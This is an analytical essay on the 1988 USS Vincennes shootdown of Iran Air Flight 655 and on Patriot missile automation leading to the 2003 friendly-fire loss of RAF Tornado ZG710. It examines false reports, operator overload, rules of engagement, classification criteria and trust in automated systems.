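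The seven accurate observations also fit an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai. The general warnings gave Rogers reason to expect an attack but no information about this particular aircraft. Only the three false items suggested that it was an attacker rather than an airliner.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people decide under pressure, treated the decision to fire as reasonable on the evidence Rogers had. On this view, the crew were looking for the story that best fitted the reports, and a hostile aircraft fitted them better than an airliner. The table supports him. An airliner would not descend towards a warship or send an F-14's code, and Rogers had no reason to think that a trusted officer was passing on errors. But this defence depends on the false reports, so anyone who accepts it has to accept that the errors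 mattered, which Crowe and Carlucci denied.

Without the three false items, the list is close to Crowe's list of the problems that Rogers "could not control or discount". The ship was fighting boats, the aircraft had come from a military airfield and was closing, it sent out no identifiable signals, nobody answered the warnings, and time was short. Every item was true of Flight 655. If they were enough to justify firing, any airliner that took off from Bandar Abbas during a gun battle, flew towards a US ship and missed the radio calls was liable to be shot down. Fogarty came close to accepting this when he wrote that any aircraft approaching a US ship could be considered a threat unless someone identified it by sight, although one above 25,000 feet would probably escape suspicion.

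### The view from USS Sides

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, had much of the same radar picture as Rogers through the Link 11 data link. His officers told him the aircraft was an F-14, the label the Vincennes had given it. David Evans, a retired Marine officer, interviewed Carlson for the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* (1993).

Carlson recalled that when he first looked, the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet and flying at 350 knots. When he asked, his crew told him it was not sending out radar signals. He then had them point a missile-guidance radar at it, a warning that usually made Iranian military pilots turn back, but the aircraft did not turn and kept climbing. He decided it was not a threat because it was slow and climbing, its radar was off, it was well within range of his missiles, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship.

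Carlson and Rogers both believed the aircraft was an F-14, but only Rogers fired, so the identification alone cannot explain the difference. Altitude may explain it, since Carlson saw the aircraft climbing and Rogers was told it was diving. This supports Crist's view that the last report mattered.

But Carlson faced an easier question than Rogers, because he was judging the threat to his own ship. The Sides was outside the gun battle, and the aircraft was crossing her path while flying almost straight at the Vincennes. Fogarty recorded how far the aircraft would pass from the Sides as one of Carlson's reasons for dismissing it, but Carlson did not include this among the reasons he gave Evans four years later.

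Carlson told Evans that he was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would shoot, and went through the evidence again. Then he began to doubt himself, because an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard might know something he did not.

The captains also differed on what an F-14 could do. According to intelligence the Vincennes received on arriving in the Gulf, Iran had no record of bombing with F-14s, and one modified to do so would have to come within 2 miles of its target. Rogers and Fogarty thought an F-14 might also carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles. If so, a captain who waited for clearer information would have been within range of an attack.

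Neither crew seems to have drawn a conclusion from the aircraft's lack of reaction to missile-guidance radar. The Vincennes had also pointed its radar at the aircraft, at about 20 miles, and got no reaction. Fogarty noted that airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such signals, so they should not be expected to respond. A determined attacker might also ignore the radar, but in Carlson's experience most Iranian military pilots did not. The lack of reaction was therefore some evidence that the aircraft was an airliner.

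A correct identification was also lost aboard the Sides, which was not in a gun battle. Some of Carlson's crew had recognised the transponder code as a civilian one, but he learned this only after the missiles had hit. Carlson accepted part of the blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes his September 1989 article in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, where he regretted that he "did not think to push for a reevaluation" of the IFF reading. He told Evans that the ships had had enough information to prevent the shootdown, and that the investigators had never addressed this.

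### How the ship came to be there

Carlson mainly criticized the ship's conduct before the airliner took off. In *Proceedings* he wrote that the Vincennes had been "consistently aggressive" for a month, and that other officers had nicknamed her "Robo Cruiser". He suspected that her crew wanted to prove the worth of Aegis in the Gulf.

Carlson and his predecessor on the Sides, Captain Robert Hattan, gave Evans an example from 2 June, the second day of the Vincennes's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. Rogers took control of the Sides and ordered her to follow close behind the Iranian ship. Hattan protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters in Bahrain released the Sides from Rogers's control and told the Vincennes to back off. In his book, *Storm Center*, Rogers presented himself as the cautious one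 and dated the event 14 June, a date he later conceded to Evans was wrong.

Early on 3 July, a superior ordered the Vincennes north to investigate small boats near merchant ships. The boats later fired on the cruiser's helicopter, which gave Rogers his reason for pursuing them. Evans reported that the helicopter had been under orders to stay at least 4 miles from the boats, and that its pilot had testified to going within 2 or 3 miles. The pilot denied this in a letter published in 1992. Carlson thought the boats might have fired only warning shots.

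The order of the next events is important to the dispute. Evans combined the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report with testimony that Crowe gave to Congress in 1992. In Bandar Abbas time, they run as follows:

- **10:09.** The task force commander asked the Vincennes to confirm that the boats were not leaving. Her crew reported that they were closing.
- **10:10.** The Vincennes and the Montgomery crossed into Iranian territorial waters, which extend 12 miles from the coast.
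- **10:11.** Rogers received permission to fire.
- **10:12.** The boats turned towards the ships.
- **10:13.** The ships opened fire.

If Crowe remembered the time of the turn correctly, the crew reported that the boats were closing about three minutes before the boats turned. Both statements could be honest, because a ship chasing a boat at high speed gets closer to it even when the boat is running away. But the task force commander wanted to know whether the boats were leaving, and on this evidence they probably were.

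Evans also watched a video that a Navy camera team recorded aboard the cruiser. He saw Iranian crewmen relaxing as the ships passed, and shots from the boats falling hundreds of yards short after the Vincennes opened fire. Rogers had told investigators that bullets or shrapnel hit the bow, but Evans saw only shallow dents with the paint intact. Fogarty accepted that the boats had fired on both ships, and the Montgomery's captain testified that his lookouts had reported small-arms fire.

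*Newsweek* made the ship's position a public issue with its cover story of 13 July 1992, "Sea of Lies", in which John Barry and Roger Charles accused Rogers of recklessness and the US government of a cover-up. Crowe told the House Armed Services Committee that month that the evidence was slim and the charge of a cover-up false. But he confirmed that the ship's tapes showed it crossing into Iranian waters, and defended this as innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to sail through another country's territorial sea. Evans answered that Rogers "wasn't passing anywhere". That seems right, since a ship that has obtained permission to fire on boats is not simply sailing through. Rogers continued to deny that he had been in Iranian waters.

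The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had already reported in December 1988 that the Vincennes had been well inside Iran's waters. According to Evans, ICAO relied on navigation data supplied by US naval officers. The unclassified version of Fogarty's report did not mention that the ship had entered Iranian waters. Evans suggested that the presidential election of November 1988 made officials reluctant to disclose more, but he offered no direct evidence.

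ICAO's investigators also examined the radio warnings. Ghasemi writes that they found the calls had gone out on the wrong frequency and to a non-existent "Iranian F-14", but this is true only of the calls on the military frequency. Evans gives a more careful account, based on the Navy's submission to ICAO, in which only one warning was clear enough that the airliner's pilot could not have thought it was meant for someone else. The Sides sent that warning 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired.

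### A ship in the wrong setting

Gene Rochlin, who studied large technical organizations at the University of California, Berkeley, put less weight on Rogers's character. In *Trapped in the Net*, his book on the unintended effects of computerization, he treated the shootdown as a failure of the larger system of people, machines and procedures in which the crew worked. Ghasemi, who lists Rochlin's chapter among his sources, similarly argues that the Navy sent the Vincennes into a situation she was not designed for, a limited fight amid heavy civilian traffic, because it thought her the ship best able to make quick and accurate judgements.

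Fogarty's findings support much of this. He wrote that the Navy had designed its methods for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. He also wrote that its weapons could often reach farther and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. The Vincennes had left San Diego five days after receiving her orders, so she missed two exercises that ships normally completed before Gulf duty.

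Rogers had also rearranged his team for the Gulf. He moved Lustig to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over as coordinator of the ship's own air defence. Fogarty found that this left the coordinator working largely as a console operator. Lustig was responsible for the air threat to the whole group of ships as well as his own, and was the main voice on the radio to headquarters. Fogarty concluded that this combination reduced Lustig's ability to assess the aircraft independently. Crist thought the change removed a check on the reports, although he did not believe Rogers could have foreseen it.

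This makes overload partly a result of how Rogers and the Navy had organized the work, but it does not show that the Navy was wrong to send the ship. Crowe defended the choice, arguing that Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles could hit a ship within seconds of launch and that an Aegis cruiser was the best defence against them. Evans used this argument against Rogers, reasoning that a ship sent to protect others from Silkworms should not have been chasing small boats close to the Iranian coast. The organizational account is also limited, because the captain of the Sides, which belonged to the same task force and operated under the same rules, saw no reason to fire.

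### The first public statements

Crowe's first public account of the shootdown was wrong on several points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* (1988) compared his statements with Fogarty's findings.

| Subject | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 miles an hour | Between 400 and 475 miles an hour |
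| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Flight path | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Transponder | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | No evidence of military signals |

These errors probably came from the ship. Crowe's figures closely match those in the ship's official message after the shootdown, which gave a speed of 445 knots, or about 510 miles an hour, so he need not have invented them. But he presented the crew's unchecked account as fact, and others then relied on it. Two days after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times commentary *Now, Something Worse in the Gulf Than War* asked readers to put themselves in the captain's place, with an aircraft approaching at 450 knots outside the airline corridor.

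Officials corrected those points within seven weeks but took longer to correct claims about the ship. On 4 July President Reagan wrote to Congress that the Vincennes and the Montgomery had been operating in international waters. Ten days later Vice President George Bush told the United Nations that the Vincennes had acted in self-defence after coming to the aid of a neutral ship under attack. Fogarty's timeline does not support this. It records that the Montgomery's crew heard explosions that morning and saw Iranian boats approach a Pakistani merchant ship, but that no merchant ship asked for help. Crowe publicly confirmed the entry into Iranian waters only in 1992. Confusion among the crew can explain the wrong altitude and speed, but not why the claim about the ship's position went uncorrected for four years, because the ship's computers had recorded where it was.

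### False reports and the readiness to fire

Overload explains the false reports best, especially the unchecked altitude, but it does not fully explain them. The transponder panel was misread largely because of its design. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the failure to find Flight 655 on the schedule partly to the darkness of the room and a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

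Overload cannot explain why the ship was in a gun battle, because the decisions that led to the battle came before the overload. Evans argued that Rogers could have gained time by approaching more slowly, but how much time is hard to estimate. Thirty minutes at 30 knots would have taken the ship 15 miles north, a distance the airliner covered in two and a half to three minutes. But the positions in Fogarty's report suggest that the Vincennes was only about 5 miles farther north when she fired than she had been some 45 minutes earlier, a distance the airliner covered in about a minute. The chase probably did more harm by distracting Rogers. Without it, he would not have been watching small boats on his display, with a jammed gun and his ship heeling over in a sharp turn, while Lustig told him about the aircraft.

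Overload also does not explain how ready Rogers was to fire. Before anyone reported a descent, he had announced that he would shoot at 20 miles, and his rules of engagement did not require him to wait for an attack. At the August press conference, Crowe said Rogers had never received clear evidence that the aircraft "had not come to participate" in the battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A captain who needs proof that an approaching aircraft is harmless, and has less than a minute to decide, will usually fire if he does not get it. On 3 July the proof was the aircraft's civilian transponder code, which nobody aboard could look up, and its climb, which nobody reported to Rogers at the end.

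## Why Patriot was built to engage largely automatically

The officers of the Vincennes identified Flight 655 and decided to fire on it themselves, working under heavy pressure and communicating largely by voice. Patriot's designers expected its crews to face many aircraft at once, so they had a computer do most of the work of identifying and ranking targets and guiding missiles. That made sense for a mass attack, but by 2003 the Army was using Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, often in automatic mode, with crews who had learned to trust the computer.

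### The attack the designers expected

According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for Patriot units, the system was the country's first fully automated air-defence weapon. A battalion had six batteries, each with up to eight launchers of four missiles, for a maximum of 192 missiles. The Army considered this enough to counter large numbers of attacking aircraft.

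Planners also expected the enemy to jam radio links and destroy command posts. A battery that lost contact with its battalion could exchange tracks, engagement decisions and weapon assignments directly with other batteries. Its computer would still perform a function the Army called "saturation alleviation". Saturation is an attack with more targets at once than the defenders can handle.

Automation was also attractive because it required less equipment and fewer soldiers. One Patriot radar did the work of nine radars in other systems, and the Army listed the smaller number of vehicles and soldiers among Patriot's advantages.

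*The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), traces the need for computers to the change from guns to missiles. Each anti-aircraft gun unit fired many shells at whatever threatened it. Guided missiles cost too much for that, so the Army wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. Officers therefore had to match units with targets. From the late 1950s, a command computer called Missile Mentor helped them by sending orders and status reports over data links. Its successor, Missile Minder, could also recommend which unit should engage which aircraft, or generate the orders itself. Both were separate from the weapons they directed, but Patriot's engineers put part of this logic into the weapon so that its own operators could handle more targets and fire sooner.

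### How many decisions a crew can make

A simple calculation shows when human decisions become the limit. The Army kept Patriot's performance data in a classified manual, so the figures below are round numbers chosen for illustration:

- The battery starts tracking all the targets when they are 60 kilometres away, and must hit each one before it comes within 15 kilometres.
- An aircraft flies at 250 metres a second, or about 485 knots, and a ballistic missile at 1,500.
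- A Patriot missile averages 1,000 metres a second, so it needs 15 seconds to reach a target at 15 kilometres.
- The crew decides on one target at a time and fires one missile at each.

An aircraft takes 180 seconds to cover the 45 kilometres between the two distances. The last Patriot missile needs 15 seconds to reach its target, so the crew has 165 seconds for all its decisions. A ballistic missile covers the same distance in 30 seconds, which leaves the crew 15. At s seconds per decision, the crew can deal with (T − F) / s targets, where T is the time the target takes to cover the distance and F is the flight time of the Patriot missile.

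| Seconds per decision | Aircraft | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 3 |
| 10 | 16 | 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 0 |

A full battery had 32 missiles ready. In a massed raid, a crew that needed ten seconds per decision could fire only half of them. To fire all 32, it would have to make each decision in about five seconds.

Patriot could engage aircraft faster than an operator could examine them one by one. According to a trade publication cited by Watts and Bode, it can track up to 100 targets and guide nine missiles at a time. If an average flight lasts 30 seconds, the battery can launch a missile about every three seconds, or engage a new aircraft about every seven if it fires two at each. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of 100 tracks would need almost 17 minutes to look at them all once.

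Two of the assumptions matter a good deal. The first is that the Patriot missile reaches 15 kilometres in 15 seconds. If it took 30, the crew would lose only a tenth of its time against aircraft but all of it against ballistic missiles. The second is that the targets arrive close together. If one aircraft came into range every ten seconds, a crew that took ten seconds per decision could keep up indefinitely. If one came every eight seconds, the crew would fall behind by two seconds each time, but the battery would run out of missiles before the delay kept it from engaging a target.

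Real crews can do better than the table suggests, because neighbouring batteries share the targets, the computer puts the most urgent ones first, and an operator may need only a moment to approve an obvious one. These raise the limit but don't remove it. The calculation covers only speed, however, and a computer that decides in a fraction of a second can act just as quickly on a wrong identification.

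The right-hand column of the table matters more for Iraq than the left. The designers of 1987 needed automation because of the number of targets, but a battery that defends against ballistic missiles needs it even for one, because of time pressure rather than overload. A crew may be unable to keep up with a single missile in an otherwise empty sky.

### What the computer did and what the crew could stop

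In 1987 the control station was a shelter on the back of a five-ton truck, where two of the three crew members sat at display consoles. During an engagement, the work went as follows:

1. The radar detected an object, and the computer began to track it.
2. The radar queried the object's transponder, and the system identified the track as friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile.
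3. The computer put the targets in order of priority.
4. In semi-automatic mode, an operator selected a target and ordered the engagement. In automatic mode the computer did this, and the operators mainly watched.
5. The computer sent guidance data and a launch time to a launcher, which then ran its own countdown.
6. The radar and computer steered the missile towards the target. Just before the intercept, the missile began sending back what its own receiver detected, and the computer used this to correct its course.
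7. The system evaluated the result and recorded it.

The two modes differed only at the fourth step. According to a later U.S. Army manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the computer evaluates all the tracks, identifies which are hostile and threatening, ranks them for engagement, and shows the operators the result. An operator in semi-automatic mode therefore chose from a list on which the computer had already marked the hostile targets.

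The engineer Thomas Sheridan set out a ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. These steps roughly match Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. Although the modes are only one step apart, a crew that does nothing prevents an engagement in semi-automatic mode and allows it in automatic mode.

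Both operators knew what was in the sky only from their displays and what other units told them. If they doubted an automatic engagement, they could override the computer's decision, take the launchers out of ready status beforehand, or abort a missile in flight. All of these depended on somebody noticing within seconds that the computer was wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, the lead author of the 2005 report, describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. Operators had few points at which they could influence the computer's reasoning while it worked, short of stopping the engagement.

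### Rules from a nuclear defence system

Hawley is an engineering psychologist and a former air-defence officer. He took part in development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in January 1984, and later led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the 2003 shootdowns. He recalls an engineer at Patriot's main contractor telling him that the rules for automatic mode were adapted from those in Safeguard, the first US system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

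Safeguard's crews gave permission to start, and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for defending against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where commanders would accept a very high risk of error. Patriot works in lower airspace, where there is more traffic and objects are harder to tell apart. Automatic engagement is safe when almost everything approaching is an enemy warhead, but it is dangerous when friendly aircraft are flying home through the same area.

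The only evidence for the Safeguard connection is one conversation, which Hawley described in print decades later. The connection is plausible, but nothing in the Army's 1987 manual confirms it. If true, it weakens the idea that the planners designed automatic mode specifically for Patriot's needs. Hawley writes that they included the mode partly because it was available and partly because a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War situations.

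Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. He called its rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Some in the Army preferred automatic mode, but according to Hawley the first guidance told units not to use it. The U.S. Army's 1987 description of the control station left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures. Either the guidance had loosened within three years, or those procedures contained the restriction. The equipment allowed automatic fire from the start, so commanders could drop the restriction without redesigning the system.

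### Scuds and the 1991 Gulf War

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot in stages to give it a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The first real test came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scuds, crude missiles of this type, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Hawley considered ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for people to take a direct part in them. Semi-automatic mode did not give the crews enough help, so they switched to automatic.

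This reversed the original arrangement, in which people made the routine decisions and automatic mode was an option for a mass air attack. Now a single incoming missile was reason enough to use it. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that Patriot crews had engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both the 1991 and 2003 wars.

The Army regarded 1991 as a success for automation, though the number of Scuds Patriot destroyed is disputed. Hawley declined to take a side, but he cited the 1992 congressional testimony of Theodore Postol, a critic of the system who argued from optical evidence that Patriot had often missed. A poor hit rate would have been a reason for less confidence in the system as a whole, but it would not show that crews could have managed without the computer, because a missile can miss even when the computer launches it in time.

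Another reason for caution came from the 1991 war. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to wrong classifications in automatic mode. None led to a shootdown, and the reports cannot show how often this happened, but they involved the same kind of error that killed three airmen in 2003.

Hawley began warning the Army in 1992, while working on a command-and-control project at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of its air-defence school. He told the people who developed the system and its training to be careful with automatic mode, but by his own account this had no effect. He also wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, which was not published until 2005. He had a personal stake in showing that his warnings were right, but some of them predate the 2003 shootdowns, since the Army's own research institute published Hawley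 (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, nine years earlier.

By the time the Army issued *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), it was preparing its Patriot units mainly for contingency operations, in which US forces deploy overseas at short notice. The United States could expect to control the air in such a war, so a battery would see many friendly aircraft and perhaps a few enemy missiles, nearly the opposite of the raid that the 192 missiles were for. The manual was for use in any theatre, but the automatic mode was still designed for a crew with no time to check.

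### "Trusting the system without question"

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a history of the Army's human-factors work on the system, sums up the habits that Patriot units had acquired by 2003 as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". It attributes them largely to Patriot's apparent success in 1991.

Each of them makes sense for the attack in the calculation. A crew with 15 seconds has to react quickly, and engaging early can leave time for a second shot if the first one misses. A crew that has no time to check the computer gains nothing by doubting it. In a mass attack, an operator who insisted on examining each track could let some attackers through. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, and that operators who trust the system too little can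 also cause a failure.

The same habits work badly when the track might be a friendly aircraft. Firing early leaves a crew less time to ask another unit what it sees, or to notice that a supposed missile is flying like an aeroplane. Hawley's main objection is that the Army taught crews one attitude for all situations. It could have taught them to trust the computer in a heavy attack and question it in a quiet sky.

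Training reinforced this attitude. According to Hawley, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991 and often put inexperienced soldiers in the most important positions. Units practised air battles much as they practised moving the equipment to a new site, as a sequence of steps to master. Crews who performed the steps correctly qualified to join the unit's operational rotation. The Army board that investigated the shootdowns criticised these "rote drills" and concluded that crews trained to such a limited standard should not operate such a lethal system.

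A drill prepares soldiers well when the next event resembles the last one, and a crew may even be faster and more reliable for not stopping to think. But when the computer has labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew needs to stop and think, because the correct action is to refuse the next step. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines positive human control of such weapons as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, that comes from conscious problem solving rather than from following the computer's recommendation.

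For about 20 years the US Department of Defense had required human control over its air- and missile-defence weapons but never clearly defined it. Hawley thinks people in practice treated the requirement as met if somebody was sitting at the console. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

A series of operational tests had also shown the Army that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully corrected the problem and that crews had not been told about it in their training or written procedures. Many in the Patriot units believed that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic or anti-radiation missile. Officials assumed that operators would catch its errors, but nobody tested this assumption, and the Army had taught crews not to question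 the computer.

### The saturation that did not come

The threat of mass attack explains much of Patriot's design, but not the use of automatic mode in Iraq. Apart from self-defence, Patriot's only job there was to stop ballistic missiles, and the whole force faced nine of them in 30 days. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss after the war, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which fits time pressure much better than saturation.

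The argument from speed did still apply. A ballistic missile leaves about the same few seconds whether it comes alone or with twenty others, so the Army had good reason to use automatic mode against the nine. Three things follow from the fact that they were so few:

- Commanders could have afforded to treat each engagement as an exceptional event that deserved a second opinion, provided that the opinion came within seconds.
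- A battery did not need to save time by trusting the computer about every track, because there was no queue of other targets waiting.
- The crowded part of the picture was friendly, with about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, and the main danger was a wrong label on one of them.

A crew that has seen nothing for a day may need longer to understand a sudden warning than one that is already busy, which makes a quick check harder. Hawley put the decision time for the Tornado at less than ten seconds, while the RAF inquiry put it at about a minute. In less than ten seconds, even an alert crew could have done little more than look at the screen, but in a minute it could have called the neighbouring battery that relayed its messages.

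Using automatic mode only for missiles lets crews keep control over engagements with aircraft, but only if the computer classifies the targets correctly. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, it applies the faster automatic procedure to a target that the crew was supposed to judge. The more a unit relies on separate procedures for different targets, the more it depends on correct classification.

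The evidence about which mode Patriot was in during the 2003 incidents differs from one battery to the next, although accounts often treat the system as running on automatic. Hawley states that the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire until somebody made them ready. Watts and Bode describe the F-16 incident but do not say which mode that battery was in.

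Hawley does not say which mode the battery that shot down the Tornado was using. He writes that the standby order allowed Patriot to remain in automatic mode, which suggests that units were already using that mode widely. The British account, in which the crew launched the missile, fits semi-automatic mode better.

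## The Tornado classified as an anti-radiation missile

The Patriot crew that destroyed RAF Tornado ZG710 probably had to approve the shot, and so could have declined to fire. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study from the Center for a New American Security, states, in line with the British account, that the battery needed human approval for each engagement. The RAF Board of Inquiry found that most of the reasons the crew fired went back to decisions other people had made before that night.

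### The flight home

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator, were flying ZG710 back from a raid near Baghdad. Before the engines started, the ground crew had tested Mode 4 of the aircraft's transponder and found it working. On the way back into Kuwait, Main and Williams made their usual checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, Main had just begun his descent towards Ali Al Salem. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the descent began at 23,000 feet, so the aircraft had lost about 5,000 feet when the missile struck at 17,938 feet. The newspaper also reports that the battery was about 16 miles away, near the border with Iraq.

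The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its track met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol for one appeared on their screen, coming directly towards them. They interrogated the track, got no IFF reply and fired one missile.

### Eight contributory factors

The Board named the Patriot missile as the immediate cause and listed eight contributory factors. It did not rank them, but it was much more definite about the effect of some than of others. The last column of the table goes beyond what the Board wrote and gives the answer that the Board's evidence seems to support.

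| Contributory factor | What the Board concluded | Would removing it have saved the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's classification criteria | They "should have been much tauter" | Probably |
| Patriot's rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to prevent the engagement | Probably, if the crew had needed a second source |
| Firing doctrine and crew training | A delay would probably have led to reclassification | Probably |
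| Autonomous operation of the battery | A wider picture would likely have helped the crew recognise a friend | Perhaps |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded | This increased the probability of the accident | Probably not |
| The Tornado's IFF failure | A Mode 4 reply "would have prevented" the engagement | Almost certainly |
| Routes and airspace control | With better planning the aircraft "might have taken a different route" | Perhaps |
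| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading | Probably not |

Later writers have tried to shorten the list of causes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation was probably sufficient on its own to cause the shootdown, although other systems might have prevented it. CNAS argues that three safeguards failed together, namely the computer's identification, the IFF system and the human operator, and that the failure of any one or two would have been manageable. CNAS's account seems closer to the evidence, because no missile was launched until the crew acted on the wrong label. But CNAS also suggests that the misidentification may not have been preventable, while the Board's findings on the classification criteria suggest that it was.

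### The classification criteria

Patriot's programmers based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available around the world. Each type could widen the range of speeds, heights and angles that counted as a match, and the final criteria were broad enough to include a jet descending towards its base.

Criteria limited to Iraq's known weapons would probably have excluded the Tornado. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, and that its air force never joined the fighting. Planners could not have been sure of this on the third day of the air campaign, but the Board criticized the criteria for ignoring what planners already knew about Iraq. The Board's published summary gives no speeds or angles, so outsiders cannot check whether ZG710's descent would have fallen outside narrower criteria.

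British officials disagreed about how unusual the case was. Flight International (2004) quoted the ministry as describing "unique circumstances", but a senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that Patriot's targeting was so generic that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". The source's remark fits the Board's findings better. If an ordinary descent could match the profile, a working transponder was the main safeguard against the computer labelling other returning aircraft as missiles.

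The Army's tests had shown before the war that Patriot could misclassify tracks. *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's study of software in military accidents, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that the tests had found Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Ding, a political scientist, blames a development process in which the manufacturer, Raytheon, left evaluation until the system was nearly complete. He argues that earlier feedback from operators could have alerted the designers that crews would need criteria they could adapt to the threat in each theatre. The Board found such criteria missing in Kuwait.

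### The rules of engagement

The crew had obeyed the self-defence rule, but the Board objected, in effect, that the rule let a crew fire on the computer's classification alone.

The Board did not propose a specific rule, but one that required confirmation from another unit would probably have saved the Tornado. However, if the track had been a real missile, the Patriot crew might have lost their radar, and perhaps their lives, while waiting for an answer.

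The battery was operating under "weapons tight", an order that allowed it to engage any target it had identified as hostile. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that commanders should have adjusted this order for a battery that could not see the wider air picture. But even the strictest orders normally leave a crew the right to defend itself, and this crew fired in self-defence. A tighter order would have helped only if it had also changed what counted as enough evidence of an attack.

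### One minute to decide

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, ZG710 "would probably have been reclassified as its flight ...". An aircraft on its way to land would eventually have to level off, slow down and line up with a runway, rather than keep coming towards the radar as a missile homing on it would. The Tornado should therefore have looked less like a missile the longer the crew watched.

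Training encouraged Patriot units to react quickly and trust the system, and the Board counted these habits among the causes. This crew were fully trained, but their instruction had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and had not emphasized identifying false alarms. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, which was consistent with the missile label on the screen, and the doctrine, as the Board described it, did not encourage the crew to wait.

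Press reports called the operators inexperienced or newly trained, and the British coroner who examined the deaths found their training inadequate. These descriptions are compatible with the Board's "fully trained", because a crew can complete a course that does not prepare them for the problem they meet. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better, since they would still have had very little time and information with which to override the computer. The Board's point about delay partly addresses his doubt, because the crew could have avoided the error by holding fire until the computer changed its classification, without working out that the track was a Tornado.

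It is unclear how long the crew would have had to wait. If the Tornado's path had changed within the minute, they could have waited safely. If it had changed later, they would have had to let what they believed was a missile pass the point at which they could safely stop it. The Board established that delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but it did not show that a crew who believed the classification could have delayed long enough at an acceptable risk.

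Even the length of the decision is uncertain. The Times described the minute as the Tornado's flying time over the remaining 16 miles. That would take a speed of about 830 knots, which is faster than sound and unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land. At 450 knots, the same distance takes almost two minutes. The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, without naming a source. Both this figure and the Board's one minute could be right if the three minutes included repeated IFF queries and the Patriot missile's flight. At an assumed average of 1,000 metres a second, the missile needed about 25 seconds to reach a target 25 kilometres away. Together with the minute for the decision, this accounts for less than half of the three minutes.

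If the crew had the remaining minute and a half, they had a better chance to ask another unit about the track. But the Board's figure deserves more weight, because the Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel.

The crew noticed the Tornado, queried it and acted on the anti-radiation missile label, without the information that would have shown the label to be wrong. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Fifty tracks could overload an operator who had to examine each one, but the Board did not find that the crew had overlooked the Tornado, misread its data or confused it with another track.

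### A battery working alone

In the Board's findings, "autonomous" means that the battery was operating without its battalion's direct control, not that it fired automatically. FlightGlobal wrote that the missing communications equipment restricted the battery to autonomous mode and that this resulted in the wrong classification. The lack of equipment could not have caused the computer to misread the flight profile, but it made the mistake harder for the crew to discover.

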